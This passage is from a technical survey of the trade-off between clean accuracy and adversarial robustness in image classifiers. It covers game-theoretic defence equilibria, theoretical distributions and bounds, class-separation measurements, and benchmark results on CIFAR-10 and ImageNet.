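Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the clean accuracies of the accurate and the robust network, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ their accuracies under attack, with $a_1 > a_2 > b_2 > b_1$. Suppose that both networks cost the same to run and that the defender minds every error equally. In a mixed equilibrium, each side must make the other indifferent between its two options. The defender then uses the accurate network with probability $s$, and the attacker alters a share $\rho$ of all inputs, where

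$$s = \frac{b_2 - 1 + \mu}{b_2 - b_1}, \qquad \rho = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{(a_1 - a_2) + (b_2 - b_1)}.$$

This equilibrium exists if $b_1 < 1 - \mu < b_2$ and $\rho < r_{\max}$. The defender's probabilities depend on the attacker's costs, while the attacker's share depends only on the two networks.

Mądry and colleagues report that their accurate network labels 95.2% of clean images correctly, while their robust network labels 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked images correctly. This example assumes that the accurate network fails on every attacked image. It also assumes that a successful attack adds 1 to the attacker's payoff, each attempt subtracts 0.8, and failure carries no further penalty, so $\mu = 0.8$. The defender then uses the accurate network for 56.3% of inputs, and the attacker alters 14.7% of them. At that attack rate, either network labels 81.2% of all inputs correctly,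 so the defender has no reason to prefer one.

Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter much in practice. They expect attacks to take little effort and rarely be punished, which puts $\mu$ close to zero. The attacker then always attacks, and the defender only needs to compare $r_{\max}$ with the threshold $\rho$. Using published accuracies, they put this threshold at about 17% for the networks of Mądry and colleagues and about 10% for another set of defences. When $r_{\max}$ is below the threshold, they advise against defending. If the attacker controls 1% of inputs, the accurate network in the example classifies 94.2% of all inputs correctly, and the robust one 86.9%.

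The advice depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful, which Samsinger and colleagues list as open to discussion. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm, the gain $b_2 - b_1$ counts ten times as much, and the threshold in the example falls from 14.7% to 1.7%. A bank that reads cheques or a site that screens uploads could easily exceed that.

They also object that the mixed equilibrium is unstable, because a small change in the defender's probabilities makes the attacker switch to always attacking or never attacking. This is an advantage for a defender who moves first. Suppose the defender announces and commits to using the robust network for 44% of inputs, slightly more than in the equilibrium. Attacks would then succeed 79.8% of the time, just below the 80% needed to break even, so a rational attacker would not attack. The defender would label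 91.7% of inputs correctly instead of 81.2%. In a zero-sum game, a defender who may randomise gains nothing by announcing its probabilities, but in this game attacking reduces the attacker's payoff unless it succeeds often enough, so the announcement can deter attacks.

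## Does the trade-off come from the data, the network or the training?

Putting the clean loss into the payoff lets an engineer choose a balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the two conflict. They may conflict because the data allow no classifier that is both accurate and robust, because the chosen network structure is too limited to represent one, or because training fails to find one that exists.

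### A distribution that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution in which the data alone cause the trade-off. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\mu$ is small.

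With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with radius $2\mu = 0.06$ can subtract $2\mu y$ from every weak feature. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, and a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong. The first feature is so large that the attack can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

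No classifier can escape this conflict. After the attack, the weak features of an input with label $+1$ have exactly the distribution that clean inputs with label $-1$ have, and vice versa. The weak features therefore indicate the right label on clean inputs and the wrong one on attacked inputs. The first feature agrees with them in the following proportions:

| Labels indicated by the first feature and the weak features | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
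|---|---|---|
| The same | 95% | 5% |
| Different | 5% | 95% |

Within each row, clean and attacked inputs look alike. Whenever a classifier answers against the weak features, it makes an error if the input is clean and gives the right label if the input is attacked. Answering this way on some fraction of a row therefore loses that fraction of the row's clean inputs and gains the same fraction of its attacked ones. The second row offers the better exchange, with $p/(1-p) = 19$ percentage points gained under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost. If the clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

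$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

At 99% clean accuracy, $\delta$ is 0.01 and adversarial accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the classifier using only the first feature attains. The bound holds for any radius of at least $2\mu$, however much data the engineer has. The proof covers every classifier, although Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) describe the bound as a result about linear classifiers in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*.

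Tsipras and colleagues also tested real images. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 92.2% clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowered to 89.6% at radius 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. On MNIST at radius 0.1, adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, which was 99.31% for the ordinary network and 99.36% for the robust one. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on the data set and the radius. It may still be avoidable, because training may not have found the most accurate robust network.

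### How far apart are real images?

As in the earlier two-class case, a classifier that picks the nearest class never errs under attack if inputs with different labels are always more than twice the attack radius apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in the maximum norm for datasets including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broad ones such as dogs and birds.

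| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance within the training set | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is between images with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair in the training set differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one entry. An attacker who can change each entry of both images by up to eight steps can't make them identical. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues first removed a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

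Yang and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attacker moves each input by less than $r$. The moved input then stays closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its first feature is noisy and its normal distributions overlap.

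However, the theorem requires a distance between all possible members of the classes, and the measurements cover only the images in a data set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the samples good evidence. A calculation with the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues suggests otherwise. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with $d = 10{,}000$ and $\mu = 0.03$, two inputs with different labels could differ greatly in any of 10,000 independent weak features, so it is practically certain that every such pair is more than 3 apart. That is 50 times the attack radius of 0.06, a larger ratio than for any image set in the table. The sample would easily pass the test, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on the distribution.

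So the measured distances show that a classifier could label all the existing training and test images correctly under attack, but not that it would do so on new photographs, or how to find one that would. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes a related point with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. The theorem concerns a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but neither fact implies that an algorithm can learn the robust classifier from data.

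### When the structure is too limited

A network's fixed structure can create a trade-off even when the data do not. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs, each with two entries. The inputs $(0.2, 0.4)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ have label 1, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ has label 2. The attack radius is 0.1. Inputs with different labels are 0.3 apart, more than twice the radius.

A linear classifier can label all three unaltered inputs correctly, but only if its boundary passes just below the label 2 input and just above the other two. Such a classifier can protect at most one of the three inputs from attack. One that does so assigns label 2 where $f(x) = x_1 + 5x_2 - 2.9$ is positive. To protect two inputs, a linear classifier must mislabel the third even without an attack, for example by assigning label 1 everywhere.

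| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, most accurate | 100% | 33% |
| Linear, most robust | 67% | 67% |
| Two hidden ReLU units | 100% | 100% |

The last row uses $f(x) = 0.15 - |x_1 - 0.5|$, which two ReLU units can compute, and the conflict there comes entirely from the structure.

### What remains when any classifier is allowed

Morris and colleagues study the opposite extreme, with two classes and a classifier that may label any region 1. They compare the regions that the Bayes classifier and a most robust classifier label 1. They measure geometric accuracy by the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other, within a bounded part of the input space. If the Bayes classifier labels inputs above 0.50 as 1 and the robust one labels inputs above 0.53 as 1, the distance is 0.03.

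They prove that this distance is at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp spikes. If the boundary is smooth, with limited curvature, the distance is at most of order $\varepsilon$. Under the maximum norm, this second bound also holds for certain shapes with flat sides and corners. Both bounds assume that the more likely label's advantage grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

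A rough calculation in two dimensions, with the attack measured in Euclidean distance, explains the two rates. Suppose a classifier cuts off a corner of the Bayes region to a depth $t$. The lost area is of order $t^2$ and the more likely label's advantage there is of order $t$, so the clean error rises by order $t^3$. The cut also shortens the boundary by order $t$. Since the vulnerable inputs are those within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, this reduces the error caused by attacks by order $\varepsilon t$. The reduction exceeds the rise in clean error until $t$ reaches about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. On a smooth curve, moving the boundary inwards by $t$ raises the clean error by order $t^2$ per unit of length and reduces the error caused by attacks by order $\varepsilon t$ per unit of length, so the best shift is about $\varepsilon$.

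Geometric accuracy differs from clean accuracy. When a smooth boundary moves by order $\varepsilon$, the clean error rises only by order $\varepsilon^2$, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary. Adversarial accuracy can still be low after a small shift, since many inputs may lie within $\varepsilon$ of the new boundary.

The theorem gives little information about CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. For smooth boundaries, Morris and colleagues give a constant that grows in proportion to the number of input entries. With 3,072 entries and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the bound is about 96 times another unknown constant, while every entry lies between 0 and 1. Their finite-sample version requires the number of images to grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-3n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. Ignoring constants, that is more than $10^{6{,}900}$ images. Even if images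 vary in only 26 effective dimensions, as Liu and colleagues suggested, the number is about $10^{58}$.

### When samples are limited

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, also allow any classifier, but study how quickly a method can learn from $N$ labelled inputs. They measure excess error, the amount by which an error rate exceeds that of the Bayes classifier on clean inputs. For each method, they consider the distribution in a broad family on which the method does worst.

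In that family, the more likely label can change back and forth over short distances. A classifier that follows a narrow band where the label changes is exposed to attack on inputs near the band's edges, while one that ignores the band makes errors on unaltered inputs. If the probability of label 1 changes at a limited rate, ignoring a band of width $h$ adds clean error of order $h^2$, while following it adds error of order $\varepsilon$ under attack. Ignoring the band is therefore better for robustness when $h$ is below about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. For clean accuracy, following the band is better whenever the sample is large enough to reveal it.

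This leads to a range of attack radii at which no method can learn at the best rate for both clean and adversarial error. In Zhang, Peng and Yang's worked example, the input is a single number and the radius is $N^{-1/2}$. The best method for adversarial error has an excess adversarial error of order $N^{-3/8}$. For a method that also achieves the best rate for clean error, $N^{-1/2}$, the excess adversarial error is at least of order $N^{-1/3}$. With a million samples and constants left out, these two adversarial errors are about 0.6% and 1%. Both tend to zero as the sample grows, so the trade-off is in how fast the error falls. Their ratio, $N^{1/24}$, grows very slowly.

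### What training fails to find

For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' training results are more informative than the distances they measured. Their adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.8% of unaltered training images and 93.5% of attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The architecture can therefore be accurate and fairly robust on the training images, at least under a ten-step PGD attack, but the trained network does not generalise well to new images.

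If so, a method that improves generalisation should be able to raise both accuracies. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The table gives test accuracy at radius 0.031, with the same PGD attack.

| Data and training | Clean, without dropout | Clean, with dropout | Under attack, without dropout | Under attack, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
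| SVHN, adversarial training | 91.68% | 93.05% | 54.17% | 57.90% |
| SVHN, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ | 91.83% | 93.46% | 58.12% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 83.51% | 85.20% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ | 84.46% | 84.69% | 48.58% | 52.32% |

Both accuracies rose in three of the four cases. The gains may partly come from reducing robust overfitting. Early stopping can also do this, but the table has no comparison with it.

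The public leaderboards show a larger improvement in accuracy and robustness together. The next table lists CIFAR-10 networks tested at radius 8/255. The first row gives Croce and Hein's test of the network from Mądry and colleagues. The second and third rows are from *Auto-ART* (2026), the fourth is from an older leaderboard that Carlini reproduces, and the last is the network that led RobustBench in April 2026.

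| Year of the network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Between 2017 and 2024, clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points and adversarial accuracy by almost 30. A trade-off between two networks from around the same time, such as those from 2020 and 2021, is therefore not a permanent limit. The 2023 network used 50 million generated images in training and the 2024 network used 300 million, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. The networks also became larger, so the leaderboard does not show how much each change contributed to the gains.

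ImageNet results separate the two somewhat better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives figures for RobustBench networks at radius 4/255, all measured on the same 1,000 images. XCiT and Swin are two network designs.

| Network | Parameters, in millions | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT, small, 2022 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 43.1% |
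| XCiT, medium, 2022 | 46.4 | 75.3% | 47.0% |
| XCiT, large, 2022 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 49.6% |
| Swin-B, 2022 | 87.8 | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Within the XCiT series, the larger networks were clearly more robust and no less accurate on clean images, though the differences in clean accuracy are too small to be reliable on 1,000 images. The two Swin-B networks have the same design and number of parameters, yet the later one is 3.8 points more accurate on clean images and 14.3 points more accurate under attack. So at least for the earlier network, much of the shortfall came from training, which here includes the choice of training data.

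Changes made after training have achieved less at the top of the leaderboards. On CIFAR-100 at radius 8/255, the leading network in RobustBench's April 2026 list had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% accuracy under the best known attack. Adding MeanSparse to that network appeared to raise its adversarial accuracy to 44.78% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced it to 42.25%. MixedNUTS, which combines existing classifiers without further training, ranked third, behind both versions of that network.

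The most robust ImageNet network that Bunzel reports in July 2026 has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 4/255. The second figure may also be too high, because the network uses MeanSparse, and stronger attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse networks by more than two points on both CIFAR leaderboards. Ordinary ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison reach 91.0% clean accuracy, about 12 points more than the robust network.

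### Which explanation fits which setting

The theorems can all be true because they hold different things fixed. Tsipras and colleagues choose a distribution to suit the attack radius, while Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and let the radius shrink. If the radius in the example with 10,000 weak features falls from 0.06 to 0.003, the average of those features is right 99.7% of the time under attack, and the trade-off almost disappears. Zhang, Peng and Yang let the worst distribution change with the sample size, and its boundary may fold back on itself many times. Morris and colleagues exclude such distributions by requiring that the more likely label's advantage grow steadily away from the boundary.

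The data best explain the trade-off when the classes overlap or when accuracy depends on many features that the attacker can reverse. A bank that detects fraud from hundreds of weak signals may be in this position, in which case a larger network would not help. For a linear classifier or a very small network, the model's structure may well be the cause, and an engineer can test this by trying a larger model.

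On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the evidence suggests that training accounts for much of the accuracy loss seen so far, because better training and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence about the loss that remains. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on real photographs, adversarial training improved clean accuracy with small samples but reduced it with larger ones. If a shortage of data were the whole cause, the opposite would be expected. The most robust CIFAR-10 network is still 5.8 points less accurate on clean images than Bunzel's ordinary reference network, which scores 99.44%.

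The photographs can explain only so much of that difference, because people label most of them correctly and don't notice changes of 8/255. A robust classifier about as accurate as a person should therefore be possible. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. If they are right, the data may force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only above human accuracy.
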